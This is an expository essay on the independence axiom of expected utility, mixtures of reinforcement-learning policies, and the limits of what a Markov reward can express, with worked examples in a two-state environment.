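# The Independence Axiom, Mixtures of Policies, and What Reward Can Express

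## Policies, lotteries and mixtures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward and hopes that the behaviour that collects the most on average is the behaviour they wanted. The reward is averaged because the agent's surroundings, and sometimes the agent itself, act partly at random. Decision theory has an older account of when it makes sense to rank gambles by an average. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms ranks those gambles by the average of some numerical utility. One of the four, the independence axiom, concerns mixtures. Under it, A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as a gamble between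 B and C at the same odds.

Some of what people want from an agent can be hard to express as a reward. A designer may consider two ways of behaving equally good and still object to an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin, or may insist that it does. Whether a reward can express such a preference depends on exactly what the coin toss mixes, so we need to define the terms first.

### The agent and its environment

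An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or probabilities over starting states) and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. If those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the environment has the Markov property. An environment with this property, together with a reward, is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines the environment separately from the objective to keep the environment fixed while comparing 17 ways of stating an objective, and the same separation is useful here.

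A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A deterministic policy gives a single action in each situation. A Markov, or memoryless, policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on anything that happened earlier. A history is one complete sequence of observations and actions. If the agent sees the state directly, its observations are the states.

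The running example is a cut-down version of an environment that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use for their main counterexample. It has two states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state and picks action 1 or action 2. Whatever it picks, it moves on to the second state, picks 1 or 2 again, and the run ends. (Abel and colleagues let the process go on indefinitely. Stopping after two choices keeps every history short enough to write down.)

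A deterministic memoryless policy fixes one action for each state, so there are four policies: 11, 12, 21 and 22. Policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each policy produces exactly one history, which can share the policy's two-digit name. Letting the second choice depend on the first adds no new histories, as long as both choices are deterministic.

### From a policy to a lottery

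A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Run a policy in an environment, take the history as the outcome, and a lottery over histories results. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write out the arithmetic. At every step the environment contributes the probability of the observation, given all that came before, and the policy contributes the probability of the action. The probability of a whole history is the product of these factors:

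P(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

Here e stands for the environment, π for the policy, o for an observation and a for an action. In the two-step environment every e factor equals 1, because only the agent's choices are uncertain. Policy 12 therefore gives history 12 a probability of 1. An agent that picks action 1 with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.5 in the second produces histories 11 and 12 with probability 0.4 each, and 21 and 22 with probability 0.1 each.

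The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes a preference relation as a comparison between options. The basic form is "A is at least as good as B". If that holds in both directions, the agent or designer is indifferent; if it holds in only one, the preference is strict. The options can be lotteries or policies, and writers differ on which to start from. Bowling and colleagues start from lotteries over histories and derive the ranking of policies. They define one policy as at least as good as another in a given environment if, from some length onward, its lottery over histories of each length is at least as good as the other's. The condition on length is needed only for processes that never end, so it isn't needed in the two-step environment. The ranking of lotteries does not depend on the environment, so the same goal applies across environments.

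Subramani and colleagues start from a ranking of the policies themselves, separately for each environment, and Abel and colleagues mostly do the same. This gives the designer more freedom. Two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches yield the same lottery over histories, but a designer who ranks policies directly can still rank one above the other.

### Three places for a coin

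Randomness can enter at three points, and much confusion comes from running them together.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses policy mixtures to build an agent that performs about as well as an expert it has watched, such as a driver. To mix two policies, the agent flips a biased coin once at the start of each run, not at every step, and follows the chosen policy throughout. An even mixture of 12 and 21, written ½·12 + ½·21, produces history 12 half the time and history 21 the other half, so the agent never takes the same action twice in a run.

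An agent can instead toss a fresh coin at each step. With a fair coin in each state of the two-step environment, each of the four histories has probability ¼. This agent picks action 1 half the time in each state, as does the even mixture of 12 and 21. But its two choices are independent, whereas under the mixture the first choice determines the second.

In game theory, a player who randomises over whole plans in advance uses a mixed strategy, and one who randomises separately at each decision uses a behaviour strategy. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, meaning one who remembers everything she knew and did earlier. More precisely, for each mixed strategy some behaviour strategy reaches every point of the game tree with the same probability (Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with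 Unawareness*). To imitate ½·12 + ½·21 without a coin toss before the start, the agent chooses its action in the first state by tossing a fair coin, then takes the other action in the second state. A memoryless agent cannot do this, because in the second state it cannot tell which action it took first.

Translating in the other direction, from a policy that randomizes at each step to a mixture of deterministic policies, requires no memory. An agent that would toss a coin at every step can instead toss all its coins before the start and write the results in a table, with one entry for each state and step. The table is a deterministic policy. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) contains a proof along these lines for tasks of fixed length. In the running example, tossing a fair coin in each state is equivalent to a mixture of policies 11, 12, 21 and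 22, each with probability 1/4.

The third source of chance is the environment, whose random events game theorists treat as moves by an extra player called "nature". In a grid world that Abel and colleagues use for an experiment, the agent has a 0.35 probability of slipping and moving at right angles to its chosen direction. Even a deterministic policy then yields a lottery over many histories, and the designer cannot remove the chance by choosing a different policy.

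The agent can also use randomness from the environment. Suppose the two-step environment first shows heads or tails, each with probability ½, and the agent plays 1 then 2 on heads and 2 then 1 on tails. Its policy is deterministic, but its action sequences have the same distribution as under ½·12 + ½·21. The histories differ only in that they include the toss, which they would not if the agent tossed a coin privately before the start.

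### Same frequencies, different histories

Reinforcement learning often works with a smaller object than a lottery over histories, namely the policy's state-action frequencies, also known as its occupancy measure. These are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less if there is discounting. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) defines them this way, while *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as relative frequencies, which differ only in scale.

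Counting in this way loses information, and the two-step environment is about the smallest case that shows this. The table compares the even mixture of 12 and 21 with the even mixture of 11 and 22, and includes the fresh fair coins for reference.

| Behaviour | History 11 | History 12 | History 21 | History 22 | Action 1 in first state | Action 1 in second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½·12 + ½·21 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
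| ½·11 + ½·22 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Fair coin in each state | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

Action 2 is chosen the other half of the time in each state, so the frequencies agree in all three rows. They would still agree with discounting, which would shrink every second-state entry by the same factor. Yet the two mixtures have no history in common, because an agent always changes its action between the states under the first mixture and never does under the second. The frequencies miss this difference because they record only how often each choice occurs, not which choices occur together.

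More generally, Laroche and colleagues prove that under mild conditions every policy, however it uses memory, has a memoryless counterpart with the same frequencies. The counterpart's probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the total frequency of the state. For either mixture in the table, this calculation gives the fair coins in the last row.

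Their illustration has one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the run. One policy loops nine times and then stops. Without discounting, its memoryless counterpart stops with probability one tenth at every step. Both loop nine times on average and stop once. But every run of the original policy lasts exactly ten steps, while only about 4 per cent of its counterpart's runs do, and one in ten ends at the first step.

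### Reward and expected return

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, typically on the state and the action the agent takes in it, while a history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. The expected return of a policy, or its value, is the average return over the policy's lottery of histories.

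Now let the agent follow policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise. The probability of any history h under the mixture is p times its probability under A plus (1 − p) times its probability under B, provided that the environment does not respond to the coin itself. Write G(h) for the return of the history, V for expected return, and sum over all histories:

V(pA + (1 − p)B) = Σ [p·P_A(h) + (1 − p)·P_B(h)] · G(h) = p·V(A) + (1 − p)·V(B)

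The expected return of a mixture is therefore the average of its policies' expected returns, weighted by their probabilities, which makes expected return linear in those probabilities. If 12 has an expected return of 8 and 21 has one of 4, a mixture that picks 12 with probability 3/4 and 21 otherwise has an expected return of 7. No mixture can have a higher expected return than the best policy in it. The derivation does not depend on how the return arises from the rewards, so it covers history-based rewards as well as Markov ones. It also holds when the agent sees only part of the state. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, rely on it for an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. In each environment, the payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of its parts.

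For Markov rewards, a shorter argument shows that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its policies' values. The expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's frequency times its reward. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the version for tasks of fixed length, with a separate frequency for each time step. The result follows because the mixture's frequencies are themselves weighted averages of its policies' frequencies.

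Linearity holds for mixtures in the strict sense, where a coin toss selects one policy before the run starts. It generally fails when two policies' action probabilities are averaged state by state, as *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) warns. For example, the two-step environment can be changed so that action 1 in the first state ends the run immediately and the only reward is 1, for taking action 2 in the second state. Policy 22 then has a value of 1 and policy 11 a value of 0, so an even mixture has a value of ½. An agent that averages their action probabilities instead takes each action with probability ½ in each state. It reaches the second state half the time and takes action 2 there half the time, so its value is ¼.

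### What a reward can say about behaviour

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, arguing that no scalar Markov reward can express some natural tasks, including ones that involve risk aversion. Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than affirming or refuting it.

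In an example from Abel and colleagues, Alice has a task in mind and Bob maximises whatever reward she gives him. There may not be a reward that conveys her task to him. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the reward to a notation whose meaning is a ranking of policies. The number 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards that rank the policies alike mean the same thing. A designer like Alice needs to know when a requirement on behaviour can be written as a reward to be maximised in expectation.

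## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the work that independence does

An agent that maximises expected return values a mixture of policies at the weighted average of the policies' values. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts instead with only a ranking of lotteries, and gives the exact conditions under which that ranking orders them by the expected value of some utility function. Most of the proof relies on one of these conditions, independence.

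### The four axioms

A ≿ B means that a person considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B means that she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B runs lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. Bowling and colleagues, who apply the theorem to histories, illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate, and those three outcomes are enough for the whole proof.

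Completeness requires that for all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Someone who is equally happy with an apple and a banana meets this condition, because indifference is a judgement, but someone who cannot compare justice and mercy violates it.

Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A person who ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate must rank the apple above the chocolate.

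Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1. For the person just described, some weighted coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is exactly as good as a banana. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a case that breaks this axiom, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A mixture of a good safe lottery and this outcome is better than a mediocre safe lottery when the chance of the bad outcome is zero, but worse when that chance is positive, so no probability makes the two equally good.

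Independence requires that for all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires someone who prefers apples to bananas to prefer the apple coin, for any nonzero chance of heads. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, presents the usual defence. If the coin lands tails, the choice made before the flip made no difference, and if it lands heads, the person is back to choosing between an apple and a banana. Machina does not think this settles the matter, because what people want on heads may well depend on what they would have had on tails.

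### The theorem

A ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome x a number, such that

A ≿ B exactly when Σ A(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ B(x)·u(x).

Here A(x) is the probability of x under lottery A. The utility function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions whose expectation represents the ranking are exactly those of the form au + b, for any a > 0 and any b. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

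When the outcomes are histories, the utility function from the theorem can be turned into a reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. Any ranking of lotteries over histories that satisfies the four axioms can therefore be expressed as a reward, though that reward may depend on the whole history so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which concerns timing.

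### The proof with three outcomes

Suppose apple ≻ banana ≻ chocolate, and let G(t) be the gamble that gives the apple with probability t and the chocolate otherwise. The proof turns every lottery into such a gamble and then compares the probabilities of getting the apple. The steps below follow Denti's (2015) lecture notes, *Expected Utility*.

The comparison is useful only if a larger chance of the apple is better. Independence implies that it is, as the example of G(0.52) and G(0.50) shows. Since apple ≻ chocolate, mixing both with chocolate in the same proportions gives G(0.52) ≻ chocolate, by independence. G(0.50) is a mixture of G(0.52), with weight 25/26, and chocolate, with weight 1/26. Replacing the chocolate in that mixture with G(0.52) gives G(0.52) itself. Since G(0.52) ≻ chocolate, independence gives G(0.52) ≻ G(0.50).

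Continuity implies that, for some t, the person is indifferent between the banana and G(t). There is only one such t, because a larger chance of the apple is always better. If it is 0.6, we can set u(apple) = 1, u(banana) = 0.6 and u(chocolate) = 0. With more outcomes, each one between the best and the worst gets its own t in the same way.

Next come two lotteries to compare:

| Lottery | Apple | Banana | Chocolate | Equivalent chance of the apple |
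|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 |

The last column comes from substitution. L is an even mixture of the banana and a remainder that pays the apple with probability 0.4 and the chocolate with probability 0.6. Since the banana is exactly as good as G(0.6), independence lets us replace the banana with G(0.6) without making the mixture better or worse. That leaves only the apple and the chocolate, and L becomes G(0.50). The same replacement turns M into G(0.52). When there are many outcomes, Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, replaces them one at a time and uses transitivity to link the resulting indifferences.

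Since G(0.52) ≻ G(0.50), the person must prefer M to L, even though L is more likely to spare her the chocolate. The equivalent chance of the apple is also the lottery's expected utility, so ranking lotteries by that chance is the same as ranking them by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks by expected utility satisfies independence, because the term for C appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore describe the axiom as a cancellation law.

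The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. With utilities of 20, 16 and 10 for apple, banana and chocolate, L averages 15 and M averages 15.2, so M still ranks higher. The person's ranking fixes the banana's position at 60 per cent of the way from the chocolate to the apple. Taking square roots of the original utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but moves the banana to about 0.77. L then averages 0.587 and M averages 0.555, so L ranks higher.

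Expected utility is linear in probabilities but need not be linear in money. Machina illustrates this with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $1 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, but someone with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility of wealth, who is averse to risk and satisfies independence, would value the gamble at about $9.

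### The probability triangle

Lotteries over the three outcomes can also be drawn as points in a triangle, a diagram that HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1950. In Machina's version, the horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability. A certain banana is therefore at the origin, a certain chocolate at the right-hand corner and a certain apple at the top. L is at (0.3, 0.2) and M is at (0.4, 0.4).

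An indifference curve joins lotteries that the person considers equally good. For an expected-utility maximiser the curves are parallel straight lines with slope

(u(banana) − u(chocolate)) / (u(apple) − u(banana)) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

So everywhere in the triangle, an extra 0.03 probability of apple makes up for an extra 0.02 probability of chocolate. M has 0.1 more chocolate than L, so it needs 0.15 more apple to break even. It has 0.2 more apple, so M is preferred to L.

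The same geometry follows from independence without any utilities. If A ~ B, independence gives pA + (1 − p)B ~ B for every p, so the segment from A to B lies on one indifference curve, and the curves are therefore straight. Mixing A and B with any third lottery C at the same probability gives two new lotteries that are also equally good, again by independence, so the segment between them lies on an indifference curve too. The mixing shrinks the original segment towards C without changing its direction, so the curves are parallel. As Machina observes, the slope of one curve is then enough to work out the person's preferences over the entire triangle. With more than three outcomes, the lines become parallel flat surfaces, or hyperplanes.

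### What remains without independence

A ranking of lotteries can still be represented by numbers without independence. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) cites a 1972 theorem by Jean-Michel Grandmont for lotteries over money. If a ranking of these lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, some continuous index gives better lotteries higher numbers. The theorem requires a stronger form of continuity than the existence of break-even points. Roughly, if every lottery in a converging sequence is at least as good as a given lottery A, then so is the limit.

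Such an index need not be an expectation. In the two-step environment, suppose a designer likes histories 12 and 21 equally well but wants to know in advance which one will happen. She might score a lottery by the larger of its probabilities for 12 and 21. Her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, but it scores 12 and 21 at 1 and the even mixture ½·12 + ½·21 at ½, whereas an expectation would score all three at 1. A designer who insists on a coin toss between the two histories could instead use the smaller probability, which scores 12 and 21 at 0 and the even mixture at ½.

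A ranking that violates only continuity or only completeness can still be represented with expected utilities. For rankings that lack only continuity, Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 1954 theorem of Melvin Hausner. Each utility is then a list of numbers that the person compares in order, looking at the second only if the first ones tie. In their example with the infinitely bad outcome, she minimises the chance of disaster and uses ordinary expected utility to break ties. For rankings that lack only completeness, Denti cites a 2004 result of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok that replaces the single utility function with a set of them. A is at least as good as B when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expectation.

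### Two consequences for mixtures

Independence implies that no mixture of lotteries is strictly better than every lottery in it. Suppose A ≿ B. By independence, mixing both with A in the same proportion preserves their ranking. Mixing A with itself gives A, so A is at least as good as any mixture of A and B. Applying the argument one lottery at a time extends the result to mixtures of finitely many lotteries. The proof doesn't use continuity, so the result also holds for someone who ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities, using each later one only to break ties in those before it.

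The best lotteries are exactly those that put all their probability on best outcomes. Let u* be the highest utility of any outcome. A lottery falls short of u* by

Σ A(x)·(u* − u(x)),

and no term in this sum is negative. The shortfall is therefore zero only if every outcome with positive probability has utility u*. Suppose a pear is exactly as good as an apple. Then the apple, the pear and every coin toss between them are all best, while a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of a banana comes to 0.996 at most.

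An agent usually can't bring about every lottery, because the environment limits what its policies can achieve, but the argument still applies to the policies it has. A mixture has the maximum value exactly when every policy it might select does. In the two-step environment, any coin toss between 12 and 21 is therefore optimal exactly when 12 and 21 are both optimal. A designer can't choose a utility over the four histories that makes both policies optimal but not the toss, or the toss optimal but neither policy.

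### Stronger and weaker versions

Writers use the name "independence" for several conditions, which Gustafsson (2020) sorts by strength in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. In the table, p is strictly between 0 and 1. The last column assumes completeness, transitivity and the stronger form of continuity that Grandmont's theorem needs, because break-even points alone are not enough for the equal-preference version. For example, suppose someone equally likes all gambles between an apple and chocolate that give some chance of the apple, and prefers them all to chocolate for certain. Her ranking has break-even points and satisfies the equal-preference version, but no expected utility represents it.

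| Version | Condition | Enough for the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Biconditional (Rubin, 1949) | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C | Yes |
| Strong strict preference (Jensen, 1967) | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C | Yes |
| Equal preference (Marschak and Nash, 1950) | If A ~ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ pB + (1 − p)C | Yes |
| Constant prospects (McClennen, 1990) | If pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, then not pB + (1 − p)D ≻ pA + (1 − p)D | No |
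| Weak strict preference | If A ≻ B, then not pB + (1 − p)C ≻ pA + (1 − p)C | No |

The weak strict version rules out only a reversal, so a preference may become indifference when a third lottery is mixed in. Gustafsson gives a counterexample showing that this is too weak to guarantee expected utility. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and the value of a lottery is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A sure good outcome is better than a sure neutral one. But if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures have value zero. This theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak strict version, but it isn't expected utility. It also satisfies the constant-prospects version, the version that the choices described by Maurice Allais violate directly.

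The designer who wants no coin toss violates the equal-preference version, since her complaint starts from two histories she likes equally, but she also violates the weakest condition in the table. Let D be a lottery that gives history 21 with probability 0.9 and history 11 with probability 0.1. By her index, history 12 scores 1 and D scores 0.9, so she strictly prefers 12. If each is mixed half and half with history 21, the mixture containing 12 scores 0.5. The mixture containing D gives history 21 with probability 0.95 and scores 0.95, so her preference reverses. Gustafsson uses the same method more generally. Making one of two equally good options slightly worse turns a violation that involves indifference into a reversal, provided that strict preferences survive small enough changes. He needs this step because his argument that violating independence is irrational relies on sequences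 of choices and works most directly against reversals.

### Betweenness

Betweenness, a weaker condition than independence, is enough for both consequences about mixtures. It requires that if A ≻ B, then A ≻ pA + (1 − p)B ≻ B for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the mixture ranks between its parts. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, adds the requirement that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. Akita (2024), in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences*, derives this second requirement from the first using completeness, transitivity and continuity.

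In the triangle, betweenness keeps the indifference curves straight but lets their slopes differ. An example is weighted expected utility, for which Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives the formula

V(A) = Σ u(x)·w(x)·A(x) / Σ w(x)·A(x).

Each outcome has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility. Keep the fruit utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, give the apple and the chocolate weight 1 and the banana weight ½. The indifference line for value 0.4 then has slope 1, and the line for value 0.9 has slope 3. These differences are enough to reverse a preference:

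| Lottery | Apple | Banana | Chocolate | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.467 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 0.2·L + 0.8·apple | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.916 |
| 0.2·M + 0.8·apple | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.910 |

M is preferred to L, but when each is mixed with an 80 per cent chance of an apple, the mixture containing L is preferred to the one containing M, which violates independence. Still, the weighted utility of a mixture always lies between the weighted utilities of its parts, so no mixture is preferred to all its parts, and a mixture is optimal exactly when every part is.

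Switching from expected to weighted expected utility therefore does not help a designer who wants to forbid or require the coin toss, because either requirement conflicts with betweenness. Dekel describes betweenness as the weakest condition under which preferences are both quasiconcave and quasiconvex. Quasiconcavity means that a mixture is never worse than its worst component, so forbidding the toss violates it. Quasiconvexity means that a mixture is never better than its best component, so requiring the toss violates it.

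### How independence came to be stated

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed independence among their axioms, in 1944 or in the later editions. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the omission to how the 1944 book uses the mixing operation. The book mixes "utilities", by which von Neumann and Morgenstern meant whole classes of equally good lotteries, rather than single lotteries, as a modern reader would expect. Mixing two classes makes sense only if the resulting mixtures are equally good whichever lotteries one picks from each class. This condition is the equal-preference version of independence, which the book therefore assumes without stating.

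Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the addition of masses. If we replace an object on a scale with another of the same mass, the total mass stays the same. Fishburn and Wakker point out that physicists established this fact about mass by experiment, and that the evidence on how people treat gambles goes against the corresponding claim about lotteries.

Herman Rubin, Norman Dalkey, Marschak and the mathematician John Nash all stated the condition around 1949 and 1950. Marschak and Nash were the first to publish it, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as new. Dalkey had worked out by 1949 how the condition is assumed in the book without being stated, but the explanation became generally known only after Edmond Malinvaud published it in 1952. Many later writers credited the economist Paul Samuelson with the axiom, partly because an editorial note in *Econometrica*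 did.

Samuelson's actual role bears on the difference between independence and betweenness. In 1948 Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage claimed that quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity were enough for expected utility. Samuelson convinced Savage in 1950 that they needed full independence. Weighted expected utility shows why, since it has both properties but can violate independence. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that the axiom was reasonable. Samuelson later found an argument he liked better, which the 1944 book had already hinted at. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, so the value of a basket of goods needn't be the sum of the values of its contents. But the prizes in a lottery can't complement each other in this way, because nobody receives more than one of them.

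### Mixtures of things other than lotteries

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a version of the theorem that doesn't require lotteries. They start from any set with a mixing operation, written xλy for "x with weight λ, otherwise y", that obeys three rules. Weight 1 on x gives x itself. Swapping the order of x and y and the weights together changes nothing. Mixing xλy with y, at weight μ, gives x(λμ)y. If a ranking of such a set is complete, transitive and continuous in the mixing weights, and satisfies the equal-preference version of independence at least for 50–50 mixtures, then some function represents the ranking and gives every mixture the weighted average of its parts' values. Denti notes that proving the theorem from this weak form of independence is much harder than from the usual one.

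The standard examples are convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, shows that the three rules also allow stranger cases. In one set of three elements, any mixture that gives positive weight to both x and y equals y, and in the same way y and z give z, and z and x give x. He also shows that the theorem needs less than the usual assumption that a gamble whose prizes are gambles is equivalent to a single-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Some multi-stage gambles over three prizes can count as different even when their final probabilities agree. He doubts that this extra generality is worth much and recommends working with convex sets.

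Several sets in reinforcement learning are convex, including the lotteries over histories and the state-action frequencies that policies can achieve in a fixed environment. If a function on these frequencies values every mixture at the weighted average of its components' values, it can be computed by multiplying each state-action pair's frequency by a fixed number and adding the results. The function is then expected return under a Markov reward, apart from a possible constant.

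Memoryless policies also form a convex set if we mix them by averaging their action probabilities in each state, but expected return violates independence under this kind of mixing. In the variant of the two-step environment where action 1 in the first state ends the run, policies 12 and 21 both earn nothing, because 12 never reaches the second state and 21 takes the unrewarded action there. Tossing a coin once to choose between them also earns nothing. Averaging them state by state gives the agent that tosses a fair coin in each state, and its value is ¼, which is higher than that of either policy.

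## Sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can single out

A designer often knows which behaviour would be acceptable without having a number for every outcome. Abel and colleagues start from this situation in their 2021 paper, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In their example, a designer named Alice lists the deterministic memoryless policies she would accept. This list is her acceptable set, and every policy outside it counts as bad. She then looks for a Markov reward that leads Bob, the agent, to follow one of the policies in the set.

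A reward can match an acceptable set in two ways, both judged by a policy's value, which is its expected return from the starting state. Equal realisation requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. Range realisation requires only that every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, so acceptable policies may differ in value. Any reward that achieves equal realisation also achieves range realisation, but the converse fails, as an example below shows.

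Abel and colleagues also let Alice state her task as a ranking of policies or of fixed-length histories. They consider only Markov rewards, partly because these are standard in reinforcement learning and partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length that a history-based reward may be too hard to learn from.

### A state the agent never reaches

Suppose the environment has a second state that the agent never reaches, and Alice accepts only policy 21. Policy 22 yields the same lottery over histories, so the two policies have the same value under every reward, and no reward can single out 21. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between lotteries, not to any of the axioms.

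Alice can easily avoid this problem by accepting 22 as well, which doesn't change what Bob does. If she cares what he would do in the second state, she can start some runs there so that his choice in that state affects his expected return.

### Two policies that disagree in every state

The more troublesome case needs no unreachable states. In the two-step environment, suppose Alice accepts 12 and 21 but not 11 or 22, so that Bob has to take each action exactly once. Write r₁(i) for the reward for action i in the first state and r₂(j) for the reward for action j in the second. The value of policy ij is

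V(ij) = r₁(i) + γ·r₂(j).

Adding up the values of the acceptable policies gives

V(12) + V(21) = r₁(1) + γ·r₂(2) + r₁(2) + γ·r₂(1) = V(11) + V(22).

Both sums contain the same four rewards, so they are equal. If 12 and 21 were both optimal and the other two policies worse, the left sum would be larger than the right, so equal realisation is impossible. Range realisation fails for the same reason. If Alice finds rewards that give 12 a value of 10 and 21 a value of 8, then the values of 11 and 22 add up to 18. At least one of them must therefore have a value of 9 or more, which is higher than the value of policy 21.

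The second action Alice wants depends on the first, but a Markov reward for the second action cannot depend on the first. The same example shows that Markov rewards cannot express every ranking of histories, since no Markov reward gives histories 12 and 21 higher returns than 11 and 22.

Adding a third acceptable policy makes the set realisable, but only under the weaker standard, range realisation. Let the acceptable set be 11, 12 and 21. A reward of 1 for action 1 in either state gives 11, 12, 21 and 22 undiscounted values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so range realisation succeeds. Equal realisation fails because if 11, 12 and 21 all have the same value, the identity implies that 22 has that value too.

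The environment has only four deterministic policies and so only 15 possible acceptable sets, not counting the empty one. This is few enough to check them all:

| Acceptable set | Number of such sets | Equal realisation possible | Range realisation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two policies that agree in one state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two policies that disagree in both states | 2 | 0 | 0 |
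| Three policies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All four policies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 13 |

The same problem arises in more natural tasks. Abel and colleagues give the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where a state is a pair of coordinates. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and no Markov reward gives these four higher values than all the others. Their blog post about the paper describes a robot that has to go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If a reward made both routes optimal, each direction would be optimal in every cell along the way, so it would also be optimal for the robot to step one cell clockwise and then back again, forever.

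### Which environments have such a set

The sum of values shows that the set containing 12 and 21 is inexpressible in the two-step environment, where the agent moves to the second state whatever it does. Abel and colleagues state that the set remains inexpressible for any transitions between the two states and any discount factor. One argument for this uses the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about Markov decision processes. If a policy is suboptimal from at least one state, then there is a single state where changing its action raises the policy's value there without lowering its value at any other state.

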